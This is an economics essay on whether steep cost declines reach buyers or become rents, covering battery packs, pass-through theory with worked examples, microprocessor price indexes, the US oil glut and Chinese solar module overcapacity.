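# Do Steep Cost Declines Reach Consumers or Become Rents? Evidence from Five Industries and AI

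## Where the savings from a fall in cost can go

When a product becomes cheaper to make, the savings can go to buyers through lower prices, to the maker through higher profits, or to a supplier, such as a mine or patent holder, that raises the price it charges the maker. The split matters outside the industry because lower prices leave everyone who buys the product with more money for other things, while higher profits go to the firms' owners.

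The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack, which stores the energy in an electric car, fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, head of clean transport at the research firm BloombergNEF. Costs must have fallen about as far. Even if makers kept a generous 30% of the price as profit in 2010 and nothing in 2025, their cost per kWh fell from about $1,030 to $108, or by nine tenths. BloombergNEF's December 2026 survey put the average price at $117, Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. That is a rise of 5% in constant dollars and only the second annual rise since the series began.

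### Costs, markups and margins

A battery factory's fixed costs are those that do not depend on how many packs it makes, such as the building, the machines and the research behind the cell. Its marginal cost is the cost of making one more pack, mostly materials, electricity and labour. For an AI model, training is the fixed cost and the computing time for one more answer is the marginal cost.

A markup alone is a poor guide to profit, as an invented example shows. A factory makes 10 million kWh of battery packs a year, with fixed costs of $200 million, a marginal cost of $80 per kWh and a price of $108. Its markup, the price divided by marginal cost, is 1.35. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs and depreciation (the yearly charge for the wear of buildings and machines), is only about 7%, because fixed costs use up $200 million of the $280 million it earns above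 marginal cost. If orders halve, the markup is still 1.35, but the factory loses $60 million.

The pass-through rate is the change in price divided by the change in unit cost that caused it. If the factory's marginal cost drops from $80 to $60 and its price drops from $108 to $93, the rate is 15/20, or 0.75. At a rate of 1, the whole saving reaches the buyer. Demand and competition determine the rate.

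Buyers gain consumer surplus, which is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. A carmaker that would have paid up to $9,000 for a battery pack and gets it for $6,000 has a surplus of $3,000. A price cut increases the surplus of existing buyers and brings in new buyers for whom the old price was too high.

Unit costs often fall along a learning curve, a regular drop with each doubling of cumulative output (all the units an industry has ever made). In a set of slides, the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) charts battery prices against cumulative cell production and attributes China's faster decline to economies of scale and better technology. Such charts use price as a stand-in for cost, which is safe only while margins hold steady.

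### The possible destinations

A saving can reach buyers as a lower price or as a better product at the same price. It can stay as profit at any layer of the supply chain, or go to workers or the owners of a scarce input. It can also be absorbed by the cost of idle factories. The battery industry provides some evidence on nearly all of these outcomes.

Carmakers usually buy the battery packs, so drivers benefit only if carmakers pass the saving on. German electric car prices rose for years before 2025, according to a set of IEA slides (2026). Packs were getting cheaper for most of that time. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the average price of a battery electric car in Germany fell by around 6% in 2025, partly because cheaper models became more widely available. In Mexico, where Chinese imports are plentiful, the average battery electric car now costs no more than a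 conventional one.

Quality can soak up a price cut entirely. Pack prices in North America fell 4% per kWh in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). In the same year the average battery in a fully electric car sold in the United States grew by around 5%, to 90 kWh. Multiply the two and the battery in the average car cost about what it had the year before. The saving turned into a bigger battery. (The price average also covers packs for other uses, so the match is rough.)

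Profits in the battery industry have been very uneven. The IEA puts the operating margin of the Chinese firm CATL, the world's largest battery maker, at 10–15% in each year from 2020 to 2024 and at 18% in 2025, when average pack prices fell 8%. The Korean firm SK On made repeated operating losses over the same period. LG Energy Solution, also Korean, earned more than $400 million before interest and tax in 2024, but would have lost about $650 million without American production tax credits. Many leading makers of cathode material, the most expensive component of a battery cell, have lost money heavily since 2023. Shareholders in materials firms and American taxpayers therefore paid for part of the low price in 2025, and that part did not come from lower costs.

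Some of the savings can go to the owners of a scarce input, such as lithium. The price of lithium peaked in 2022, the first year in which average battery pack prices rose. New mines take years to open, and until they do, the owners of working mines collect a scarcity rent, which is income that arises because supply cannot expand quickly, with or without collusion. Governments can also create scarcity. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which supplies almost two thirds of the world's cobalt, halted exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price of cobalt doubled. A good substitute limits what the owner of an input can charge, and the increase affected battery makers less than it once would have because the cheaper lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells contain no cobalt.

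陆 (2026), in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Tian Qingjun, an executive at the equipment maker Envision, on the fall in the price of lithium carbonate from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000. Tian estimates that this alone could cut the cost of a grid storage system by more than 15%, with part of the saving going to manufacturers' profit and part to the developers who buy the systems. This forecast comes from a seller and doesn't include the size of each share.

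Workers gain when their skills are hard to replace or when a union bargains for them. Battery plants in regions new to the industry struggle to find specialised staff, which can help employees ask for more. Governments can also intervene. In 2026, tariffs and more local production pushed North American battery pack prices up 16%, to $145, while European prices fell.

The last place the savings can go is into idle factories. By the end of 2025 the world's battery plants had a rated capacity of more than 4 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kWh). Electric vehicles took 1.2 terawatt-hours that year, a little over 70% of all batteries deployed, which implies total use of about 1.7 terawatt-hours. Rated capacity overstates what new plants can produce, since most need more than five years to get near it, but the gap is still very wide. Owners earn nothing on an idle production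 line, but buyers get lower prices because firms cut them to fill empty lines. BloombergNEF names overcapacity among the main causes of the 2025 price fall.

### When a high profit is not a rent

Rent is income above what was needed to bring a firm, worker or asset into use. An 18% margin in an industry where losses are common may be partly rent, but the size of the margin isn't enough to tell, because "what was needed" includes the return investors had to expect before they would invest.

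Some of the savings can go toward paying for factories. LG Energy Solution raised its capital spending from around $3 billion in 2021 to about $9 billion in 2024, and a firm that invests that much expects to sell battery packs above marginal cost. Operating margin subtracts depreciation but not the return that lenders and shareholders require on their capital, so a company can report an operating profit for years and still be a bad investment.

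Failed projects further raise the amount a successful one must earn to justify the investment. If ten firms each spend $1 billion on a new cell design, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, none has a good reason to start unless the winner can expect to earn $10 billion. If one firm then succeeds and earns that amount, it makes ten times its outlay, but the other nine write off theirs, so the rent across the group is zero. If the winner earns $15 billion, $5 billion of it is rent.

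Once a plant is built, its owner will keep running it at any price above marginal cost, because even a small contribution to fixed costs is better than none. A price war can therefore hold prices below the level that would have justified building the plant, but buyers' gains from those prices cannot last. The IEA expects something like this in cathode materials, where firms were still adding capacity while losing money. It expects either that weaker producers will drop out or that the survivors will gain pricing power, and both would raise battery prices.

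A fair test of whether CATL's margin is rent would compare its return on all the capital it has invested, over a full cycle, with the losses of the firms that tried the same thing. How long the margin lasts is a cruder clue. A margin that only recovers past spending should attract imitators and shrink, but CATL's has lasted six years and has lately grown, which suggests that at least some of it is rent.

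### Quality-adjusted prices

All of this assumes that one can tell how far a price has fallen, and for products that keep improving that is surprisingly hard. The price on the label is one thing. The quality-adjusted price, the price of a fixed level of performance, is another, and the two can move very differently. The best-studied example is the microprocessor, the chip that does a computer's general calculating, and the work that brought the problem into focus is by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*

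The Producer Price Index, the official American measure of what producers charge, tracked microprocessor prices by the matched-model method, which averages the price changes of chips that are on sale in two successive periods. This works well as long as makers mark down old chips when better ones appear, because the markdown shows how much the market values the improvement. Intel, the dominant producer, used to do this. Within four quarters of introduction, it cut the list prices of all its desktop chips from 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012.

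When the markdowns stop, the matched-model index may not capture a fall in the price of performance. For example, Intel might sell a chip with a performance score of 100 for $300 one year, then add a chip with a score of 150 at the same price the next year, without cutting the price of the old one. The index would show no change, because the only chip sold in both years still costs $300, even though the price per point of performance fell from $3 to $2.

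Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic index instead, a statistical method that compares prices across different models while holding quality constant. For each pair of adjacent years they fitted the equation

ln P = a + b · ln S + d · D + e

where P is a chip's price, S its score on a standard set of speed tests, D a marker equal to 1 in the later year and 0 in the earlier one, and e the part left unexplained. The coefficient d captures how much cheaper a chip of the same score became between the two years. They used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip, in case the list prices of older chips had drifted away from what buyers really paid.

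From 2009 to 2013 their preferred index fell 42% a year, while the official one fell 6% a year. Over four years, a price falls to 11% of its starting level at the first rate and to 78% at the second. List prices also support their case without the regression. The average list price of Intel's newly introduced chips fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no adjustment for quality, while the chips kept getting faster.

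The direction is more certain than the exact figure of 42%. When Byrne and colleagues replaced the speed score with technical features such as clock speed and the number of processing cores, the decline slowed sharply after 2004, much as it had in the official index. They argue that buyers pay for performance and that clock speed had stopped tracking it. Economists still disagree about how large the gap was, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the index, has moved toward Byrne and colleagues' view. *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* describes the bureau's hedonic models for desktop, notebook and server chips, with a further correction from January 2024.

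Nobody outside Intel knows why the markdowns stopped, and who kept the saving depends on the reason. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older chips, in which case buyers lost a price cut they would once have received. Or it may have kept cutting prices through private discounts to large customers, in which case the saving reached computer makers without appearing on any public list. Even an accurate quality-adjusted price would not settle such questions. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, a study of an earlier period, raises the possibility that changes in Intel's profit margins, as well as cheaper or better chips, moved the index.

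Every price series for a fast-improving product depends on which improvements its unit of measure captures. Dollars per kilowatt-hour is a partial quality adjustment, since it ignores how fast a battery charges and how long it lasts. The average price per kilowatt-hour also combines different types of battery. In 2025, LFP packs cost $81 per kWh and nickel-based packs $128, so the average drops when buyers switch to LFP, even if neither price changes. The same choice of measure arises for a watt of solar capacity, a television of a given size and sharpness, a gigabyte of memory, or an AI model's answer at a given level of ability. If the measure leaves out an improvement, a saving that buyers received as quality will look like one that the seller kept.

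The general question divides into three. What determines how savings split between buyers, firms and the owners of scarce inputs? How did savings split in five industries with steep cost declines (solar modules, television panels, memory chips, telecom bandwidth and cloud computing), and how are they splitting in AI? And if AI makes many goods cheaper but takes away some people's work, would the lower prices make up for the lost wages?

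## What decides how much of a saving is passed on

Economists developed most of the theory of pass-through to analyze taxes. It carries over to costs, because a $1 fall in the cost of making each unit affects a seller exactly as a $1 cut in a per-unit tax would. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger 2012, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013) extended the earlier results for competitive markets to monopolies and to the cases in between.

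Most of the cases use the same hypothetical product, whose unit cost falls from $100 to $10. Demand is P = 200 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, so buyers take 50 units at $150 and 100 units at $100. Except where noted, each additional unit costs the same to make and there are no fixed costs.

### Many competing sellers

If many firms sell the same product and can all make more of it at the same unit cost, a firm that charges more than cost loses its sales to a competitor. When unit cost falls from $100 to $10, the price therefore falls by the same amount, a pass-through rate of 1. Consumer surplus, the triangle between the demand line and the price, grows from half of 100 × 100, or $5,000, to half of 190 × 190, or $18,050. Profit is zero before and after.

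Most industries cannot expand on those terms. Extra output means overtime, older machines or poorer ore, and unit costs climb. To find the rate in that case, Weyl and Fabinger start from the condition that buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer:

D(p) = S(p − t)

Here p is the price buyers pay, t is a per-unit tax (a cost saving works like a negative t), and D and S are the quantities demanded and supplied. Now change t by a tiny amount. The price moves by ρ times that amount, where ρ is the pass-through rate, and what sellers keep per unit moves by ρ − 1 times it. Demand and supply must still match, so

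D′ρ = S′(ρ − 1)

where D′ and S′ are the changes in demand and supply for each dollar of price. Solving for ρ gives

ρ = S′ / (S′ − D′) = 1 / (1 + εD/εS)

The elasticity of demand, εD, is the percentage by which sales drop when the price rises 1%. The elasticity of supply, εS, is the percentage by which output grows when sellers receive 1% more. At a price of $100, the product in the example has a demand elasticity of 1. If the supply elasticity is 3, the pass-through rate is 0.75 and firms keep a quarter of a small saving. If the supply elasticity is 1, they keep half.

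In a competitive market, buyers who hardly react to price get most of the saving. They buy few extra units when the price falls, so the increase in output pushes firms' costs back up only slightly.

### A single seller

A monopolist expands output until the revenue from one more unit equals the cost of making it. In the example, total revenue is (200 − Q) × Q, so one more unit adds 200 − 2Q. Setting that equal to the unit cost c gives Q = (200 − c)/2 and a price of 100 + c/2. When the unit cost falls from $100 to $10, the price falls from $150 to $105, so the monopolist passes on half of the saving. Profit rises from $2,500 to $9,025 and consumer surplus from $1,250 to about $4,513.

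So even a firm with no rivals cuts its price, since cheaper units make extra sales worth having. The brake is that the lower price applies to every unit. At 50 units, selling one more means giving up about $1 on each of the 50; at 95 units it means giving up about $95. Weyl and Fabinger call this amount the marginal surplus, because it is what buyers gain when output grows by a unit. The speed at which it grows enters their formula for monopoly:

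ρ = 1 / (1 + (εD − 1)/εS + 1/εms)

The last term, 1/εms, is the percentage change in marginal surplus when output rises 1%. When unit cost is constant, supply is infinitely elastic and the middle term is zero. If demand is also linear, marginal surplus rises in proportion to output, so the last term is 1 and the pass-through rate is 1/2.

The pass-through rate is different if demand has another shape. If a monopolist's customers have a constant elasticity of 3, a 1% price cut always raises sales by about 3%, and the monopolist's best price is always 1.5 times cost. When cost falls from $100 to $10, the price therefore falls from $150 to $15. A saving of $90 lowers the price by $135, a pass-through rate of 1.5. The marginal surplus is now a third of the price and shrinks from $50 to $5 as sales grow, so it restrains price cuts less. In the formula, the last term is −1/3.

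If this monopolist also starts with 50 sales, its sales rise to 50,000, its profit rises from $2,500 to $250,000, and consumer surplus rises from $3,750 to $375,000. These totals are only illustrative, because a real product is unlikely to keep the same elasticity over a thousandfold rise in sales, but the pass-through rate of 1.5 also holds for small savings.

The realistic shape of the demand curve depends on how widely buyers differ in what they would pay. Weyl and Fabinger expect low pass-through rates for a product that saves everyone about the same amount of money, and high rates for niche products that a few people value enormously. If willingness to pay were proportional to income, the spread of top incomes in most countries would imply a monopoly pass-through rate between 1.5 and 3 among rich buyers, and a lower rate among poorer ones. These are educated guesses, and *Cost pass-through*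 (2014), a long review by the consultancy RBB Economics for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, found little work that had estimated the curvature of demand in practice.

### A few sellers

Most of the industries in later sections have a few large producers. The simplest model for them is the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to make, taking the others' output as fixed, and total output determines the price. With n firms and the demand line of the example, the price is (200 + n × c)/(n + 1). For four firms, it falls from $120 to $48, a pass-through rate of 4/5.

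| Market | Price | Pass-through rate | Consumer surplus | Profit of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing firms | $100 → $10 | 1 | $5,000 → $18,050 | $0 → $0 |
| Four Cournot firms | $120 → $48 | 0.8 | $3,200 → $11,552 | $1,600 → $5,776 |
| Monopoly, straight demand line | $150 → $105 | 0.5 | $1,250 → $4,513 | $2,500 → $9,025 |
| Monopoly, constant elasticity of 3 | $150 → $15 | 1.5 | $3,750 → $375,000 | $2,500 → $250,000 |

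Weyl and Fabinger fold all four cases into one formula with a conduct parameter θ, which is 0 under perfect competition, 1 under monopoly and 1/n for n equal Cournot firms. With constant unit costs and a fixed θ, it reduces to

ρ = 1 / (1 + θ/εms)

They also give the ratio of buyers' gains to firms' gains, ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ). The ratio is 2 for the four firms, with buyers gaining $8,352 and firms $4,176, and 1/2 for the monopolist with straight-line demand. For a large fall in cost, the formula needs the average rate over the fall, weighted by quantity, but with straight-line demand the rate is constant. The complete formula has another term for how competition changes with price. Where buyers choose among several differing products, competition typically intensifies as prices fall, which raises the rate.

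A high pass-through rate does not show that a market is competitive. If demand has a constant elasticity of 3, the rate is about 1.09 with four Cournot firms and 1.5 with a monopolist. But at a marginal cost of $10, the four firms charge $10.91 and the monopolist charges $15. The rate measures how far the price moves when cost changes, and the monopolist's price has further to fall because it starts higher.

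### One firm's saving or everyone's

So far, every firm's costs have fallen together. If only one of the four firms finds the cheaper method, its unit cost falls from $100 to $10 and the others stay at $100. The price depends on the sum of the four unit costs, so it falls only from $120 to (200 + 10 + 100 + 100 + 100)/5 = $102, a pass-through rate of 18/90, or 0.2. In general, when demand is a straight line, n Cournot firms pass on n/(n + 1) of a saving they all share and 1/(n + 1) of a saving that only one of them has. As the number of firms grows, the first fraction approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.

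The firm whose costs fell now makes 92 of the 98 units sold, and its profit rises from $400 to $8,464. Its three rivals each sell two units and earn $4. Buyers gain $1,602, less than a fifth of the firm's gain. RBB Economics points out that, in this model, the fraction of a firm's saving that reaches the price depends on the number of firms, not their size, so the firm's large market share does not help buyers.

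When a second firm copies the method, the price falls to about $73, and the two firms that still spend $100 a unit stop producing. A third firm using the method brings the price to $57.50 and a fourth to $48, by which point the inventor's profit has fallen to $1,444. Anything that delays copying, such as a patent or a trade secret, therefore delays the price cut, while a saving from a machine anyone can buy spreads at once. The exact fractions depend on the Cournot model. When firms sell differing products and compete on price, rivals usually cut their prices too, and RBB Economics found theoretical support for a wide range of pass-through rates.

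### Several sellers in a chain

The firm whose costs fall often does not sell to the final buyer. The overall pass-through rate is then the product of the rates at each stage. Suppose one monopolist makes the product and another resells it, with the same straight demand line and no other costs. If the maker's cost falls by $90, the wholesale price drops from $150 to $105 and the shop price from $175 to $152.50. Each firm passes on half of the saving it receives, so a quarter of the original saving reaches the final buyer.

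A merger of the two would double that to one half, as would a contract under which the shop pays a flat fee and then buys each unit at cost. Where pass-through rates exceed 1, though, the extra stage makes the price cut larger.

### Fixed capacity

In this example many firms compete again, but their plants can make only 100 units in total. Before the saving, they sell 100 units at $100 each. Afterwards each unit costs $10 to make, but the plants still can't make more than 100, and buyers want more than 100 at any price below $100. The price therefore stays at $100. In the formula, εS is zero, so εD/εS is infinite and the pass-through rate is zero. Buyers gain nothing, and the plants' owners collect a scarcity rent of $90 a unit, or $9,000 in total.

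The rent lasts as long as capacity is short. With capacity for 150 units, the price would be $50. If each unit of new capacity costs the equivalent of $20 a year, firms keep building until they can make 170 units and the price falls to $30. The remaining $20 above marginal cost is not rent, because firms would not have built the plants without it.

### Entry and exit

High profits also attract new firms. If each of the four Cournot firms has a fixed cost of $400 a year, all four just break even at a unit cost of $100. When the unit cost falls to $10, each earns $1,444 before fixed costs, so more firms enter. Eight firms can cover their fixed costs but nine cannot, so entry stops at eight and the price ends up at about $31. Entry raises the pass-through rate from 0.8 to 0.99.

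RBB Economics reports a general version of this result, which the economist Besley derived in 1989. When the number of firms adjusts until profits are zero, the pass-through rate is above 1 if the demand curve flattens as sales grow (as it does with constant elasticity), 1 if the curve is a straight line, and below 1 if it steepens.

This favours buyers only if the new method is cheap to set up. If making the $10 unit requires a plant that costs $4,000 a year, only two firms can cover their costs, and the price settles near $73 even though anyone may enter. Most of their large margin on each unit pays for the plants.

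### Cheap American oil

Testing the theory requires a large change in costs that affects some sellers but not others. This happened in the American oil market from 2011, when new crude from North Dakota and Canada filled the pipelines from the Midwest to the Gulf Coast, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Incidence of an Oil Glut* (2012). The oil trapped in the Midwest sold at a discount. West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark, cost about $1.40 a barrel more than Brent, the North Sea benchmark, between 2000 and 2010, but averaged $12 less from 2011 to 2015.

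*The Incidence of an Oil Glut* (Borenstein and Kellogg, 2014) tests whether Midwestern drivers benefited from cheaper local crude. It compares wholesale petrol and diesel prices in the Midwest with those on the Gulf Coast, where refiners still paid world prices for crude. None of the discount was passed on, and Midwestern refiners kept it. This is a version of the capacity case. The region's refineries did not make enough fuel to supply it, so the last gallon still came from the coast, and its price followed the world price of oil. Kellogg (2014) explains that the pipelines for crude were full while those for fuel were not, which kept fuel prices in the two regions together.

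Inside Climate News' *Cheaper Canadian Oil for Refiners in Midwest Not Reflected in Prices* reports that Midwestern refiners at times made $40 to $60 a barrel on petrol in this period, against a usual $5 or so. Part of that was a transfer from oil producers, who had to accept less for oil that was no cheaper to pump. Borenstein and Kellogg concluded that new pipelines to the coast would not raise Midwestern petrol prices, since drivers there were not getting a discount. Their comparison covers one region in a short period, and anything else that raised fuel prices there relative to the coast could hide a small pass-through but would be unlikely to hide a large one.

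Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, used the same glut to separate a refiner's own costs from its competitors'. Their official data covered every refinery in the country and recorded the states where each sold its products. Refineries gained unequally from the shale boom. Some were close to the new wells but could process mainly heavy crude, whereas most shale oil is light. Others belonged to foreign producers and kept using their parent companies' imported oil.

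An early version of Muehlegger and Sweeney's study found that refiners passed on 20% of a cost change specific to their market, 35% of a national one and 95% of a global one, according to NBER's *Fracking, Oil Prices, and the Pass-Through of Input Costs* (2018). Muehlegger and Sweeney themselves describe the industry-wide rate as slightly above 100%, so it is close to full pass-through either way. Theory predicts this order. Refiners that dominated their markets also cut prices less and earned more than those with more competition.

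One study finds that refiners pass on none of a local saving on crude, and the other finds that they pass on about a fifth. Both imply that refiners keep most of it, even though they pass on nearly all of a worldwide fall in the price of crude.

### Energy costs in manufacturing

Petrol is an unusually uniform product. Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, studied several American industries (six, according to the Tax Foundation's *New Research on the Impact of Energy Taxes and the EU's Cap-and-Trade* (2020)), using changes in energy prices as the source of changes in cost. A plant's costs and prices can rise together for many reasons, such as a surge in orders, but a jump in energy prices mostly comes from outside the industry, so the response of the industry's prices can be read as pass-through.

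Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker found that manufacturers in several US industries passed on 70% of changes in energy costs in the short to medium run. Buyers' share of the burden was 25–75% smaller than under the usual assumption of complete pass-through and perfect competition. Weyl and Fabinger's ratio of buyers' to producers' burden suggests why the range is so wide. At a pass-through rate of 0.7, buyers bear 70% of the combined burden in a competitive industry but only about 41% under a monopoly, because a monopolist also loses sales on which it was making a profit. The same split applies to the gains from a cost saving, so firms with market power keep more than the 30% that the pass-through rate alone would suggest.

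Concentrated industries do not always pass on less of a cost change. *Pass-through in a concentrated industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2017) used 30 years of data on American cement and found that prices moved by more than the change in fuel costs. In theory, this requires either fairly strongly curved demand or unit costs that fall with output.

Pass-through may also depend on whether costs rise or fall. *Cost-Price Relationships in a Concentrated Economy*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, estimates that an increase in concentration like that in the US from 2005 to 2019 makes pass-through 27% larger, but mostly for cost increases. The formulas above treat cost increases and decreases alike. RBB Economics' review of earlier studies found that differences between the two appear in the short run but do not persist. If so, buyers in concentrated industries would get their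 price cuts late.

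## Solar modules: excess factories and the costs a cheaper module does not touch

The market for solar modules is close to the textbook case of many firms selling the same product. A module is a panel of linked cells that turn sunlight into electricity, and makers sell it by the watt, meaning the power it delivers under standard test light. Module buyers have received nearly all of a huge fall in cost, and in the past three years prices have fallen by more than costs. But most of what a household pays for rooftop solar goes to things other than the modules, and cheap solar power affects only a small part of the electricity bill of a household without panels.

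### From about $100 a watt to 11 cents

In the mid-1970s a watt of module capacity cost on the order of $100 in today's money. *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016), a work on solar-cell physics, puts the price at about 25 euros in 1980 and under 0.50 euros in 2014. The price fell about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a rate that amounts to 89% over ten doublings. On 30 September 2026 a common type of Chinese module sold for export at $0.1075 a watt before shipping, roughly a sixth of the 2014 price, according to *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), an analysis from SMM, a Shanghai firm that tracks metal and solar prices.

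A learning curve describes such a fall in cost without explaining it. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik wrote module cost as an equation and calculated how much the change in each variable had contributed to the decline. MIT News reported that the largest contribution at the device level came from conversion efficiency, the share of the sunlight's energy that a module turns into electricity.

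Efficiency matters so much because makers buy glass, silicon and frames by the square metre but sell watts. The median module on an American home was 13.0% efficient in 2003 and 20.9% efficient in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage 2025 Data Update* (2025). Under test light of 1,000 watts per square metre, that increase raises output from 130 to 209 watts per square metre, so any cost fixed per square metre falls by 38% per watt.

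Kavlak and colleagues found that, of the causes behind the engineering changes, public and private research lowered costs the most over the whole period. After 2001, economies of scale contributed almost as much. Policies that enlarged the market encouraged both, so the taxpayers and electricity customers who funded early solar subsidies paid for part of what today's buyers save.

### Why the makers kept so little

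Standard modules are much alike, and developers of large solar farms buy enough of them to bargain hard. SMM reports that Chinese makers had to keep offering discounts in 2026 just to maintain shipments.

Entry was also cheap. From the mid-2000s, the Chinese government directed its industrial policy toward solar. In *The Incidence of the U.S.-China Solar Trade War*, Houde and Wang (2024) describe subsidies that included a credit for half of value-added tax, free or discounted land from local governments, cash grants from cities and provinces, and cheap loans from state-affiliated banks. By 2015 China was the largest producer. When a city government pays for part of a factory, more firms can cover their fixed costs, and the industry ends up with more plants than sales alone would support.

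A rush of factory building began in 2020, and new plants kept opening after growth in installations had slowed, according to the Yicai article *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026). Prices began to fall in late 2023, first for polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers, and then for wafers, cells and modules. Demand in China has since fallen by more than half, from 240 gigawatts (billion watts) of new solar capacity in the first nine months of 2025 to 111 in the same period of 2026. At the end of October, polysilicon makers held about 587,000 tonnes of stock, enough to meet Chinese demand for more than six months at November's rate.

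With so many production lines idle, the price settles near the cost of running an existing plant. TCL Zhonghuan, a large wafer maker, told shareholders that prices were moving in a narrow band around cash cost, which excludes depreciation. Most firms therefore report losses. The IEA found that more than 90% of major Chinese manufacturers were doing so, according to *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026).

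陆 (2026), *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*, reports the net losses of the six largest makers for January to September 2026 and, for most of them, the percentage change from a year earlier. The 2025 column is calculated from those changes.

| Net loss, January–September (billion yuan) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tongwei | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Longi | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| TCL Zhonghuan | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| JA Solar | 3.6 | 3.6 |
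| Jinko Solar | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Trina Solar | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| All six | about 26 | about 25 |

Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026) puts the 2026 total at about $3.7 billion. By September 2026, Longi had lost money for twelve straight quarters, including all of 2024 and 2025, and its liabilities had grown from 57% to 67% of its assets. Losses narrowed at most of the six companies in the third quarter. Jinko's shrank from 1.7 billion yuan to 0.3 billion, but Trina went from a tiny profit to a loss of 1.7 billion.

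Longi shipped 48.6 gigawatts of modules in the nine months and Jinko 44.6. If all their losses came from modules, Longi lost about 1.4 cents per watt and Jinko about 1.1, or 10–13% of the September export price. Both firms also sell other products, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, shareholders and lenders, rather than cheaper production, seem to have funded a discount of about a tenth of the price.

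Other parts of the industry did better. Of the 99 listed Chinese solar companies that 魏 counted, 56 made money, and their combined profit of 36 billion yuan nearly offset the losses of the rest. The profitable companies included makers of inverters, which convert a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, and makers of the film that seals the cells. Several also earn money outside solar, so not all of this profit is a share of the savings from cheaper solar.

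A distinctive product helps a module maker's profits, but only somewhat. *透视光伏行业三季报* (殷, 2026), an article on the industry's third-quarter results, reports that Aiko was the only one of eight leading makers to earn a profit, 45 million yuan. Without one-off items, it would have lost 25 million yuan. Aiko places all the electrical contacts on the back of the cell, where they cast no shade, and charges 10–50% more abroad than rivals charge for standard modules. In SMM's September export prices, the premium for one large back-contact format was only about 13%.

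### Beijing's campaign against price wars

Chinese officials call the problem *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning exhausting competition that brings no improvement. Their campaign against it has pushed firms to restrain output and stop selling below cost. Three mandatory national standards will take effect on 1 January 2027. They limit the energy that polysilicon and wafer plants may use and set minimum efficiency grades for modules and inverters, so older plants will have to upgrade or close. JA Solar's managers expect capacity that does not meet the standards to leave the market by the end of 2026.

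Using standards to close plants raises prices for buyers. While makers sell below full cost, their shareholders are subsidizing buyers, and a moderate price rise only ends that subsidy. If the standards remove so much capacity that prices go well above full cost, the surviving firms will collect a scarcity rent. With polysilicon plants expected to run at 35% of capacity in October, that still seems far off.

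The government has also withdrawn a rebate that let module exporters reclaim part of the value-added tax on their inputs. It cut the rate from 13% to 9% in December 2024 and ended the rebate in April 2026. Because this raises costs for every Chinese exporter at once, a competitive industry should pass on almost all of the increase.

Makers have found it hard to raise prices. In August 2026, with material costs rising, some raised their asking prices by 0.3 to 0.45 cents a watt, but by the end of September the price that SMM tracks had recovered only 0.2 cents from its low and was still below its early July level. Distributors were clearing old stock made at lower cost, which gave buyers an alternative. European prices rose in October after two months of decline (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*). By early December prices were climbing in the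 major markets even though the glut persisted, according to *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026).

The United States is almost a separate market. Casey (2026) reports in *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%* that the median price of imported modules there rose by more than 40% after the government imposed tariffs under Section 232, which allows import restrictions on national-security grounds. *US solar module inventories hit record as prices ease ahead of tariffs* (2026) reports that American buyers built up record stocks before minimum import prices took effect on 4 December. Modules in America now cost more than $0.40 a watt, nearly four times the Chinese export price.

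### What an American roof costs

Even so, the module is a small part of what an American household pays for a solar system. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the median price of a home system in 2024 was $4.0 a watt before incentives. That is about $29,000 at the median size of 7.2 kilowatts. The module and inverter made up about 20% of the price, and the rest went on finding customers, labour, permits, grid connection, loan fees, taxes, the installer's profit, and minor hardware such as mounts and wiring.

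Until 2014, cheaper modules were the main reason the installed price fell. Since then the price has fallen by only $0.1–0.2 per watt a year, mostly because other costs fell. Cheaper modules can now lower it only a little further. If American installers could buy modules at the Chinese export price instead of $0.40 per watt, and passed on all the savings, a median system would cost about $2,100 (7%) less.

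How a customer pays makes a larger difference. Systems bought with a loan had a median price of $4.7 a watt, against $3.5 for cash, partly because the price includes lenders' fees. That gap doubled between 2017 and 2024. Among the 100 largest installers, median prices ran from $2.7 to $6.5 a watt, even though the equipment is similar. Quotes on EnergySage, a website where households compare installers, had a median of $2.49 in the second half of 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Expiring incentives led to record demand, more diverse market for residential solar* (2026). Those systems were larger than average, which lowers the price per watt, but the difference in price also suggests that many households buy without comparing offers.

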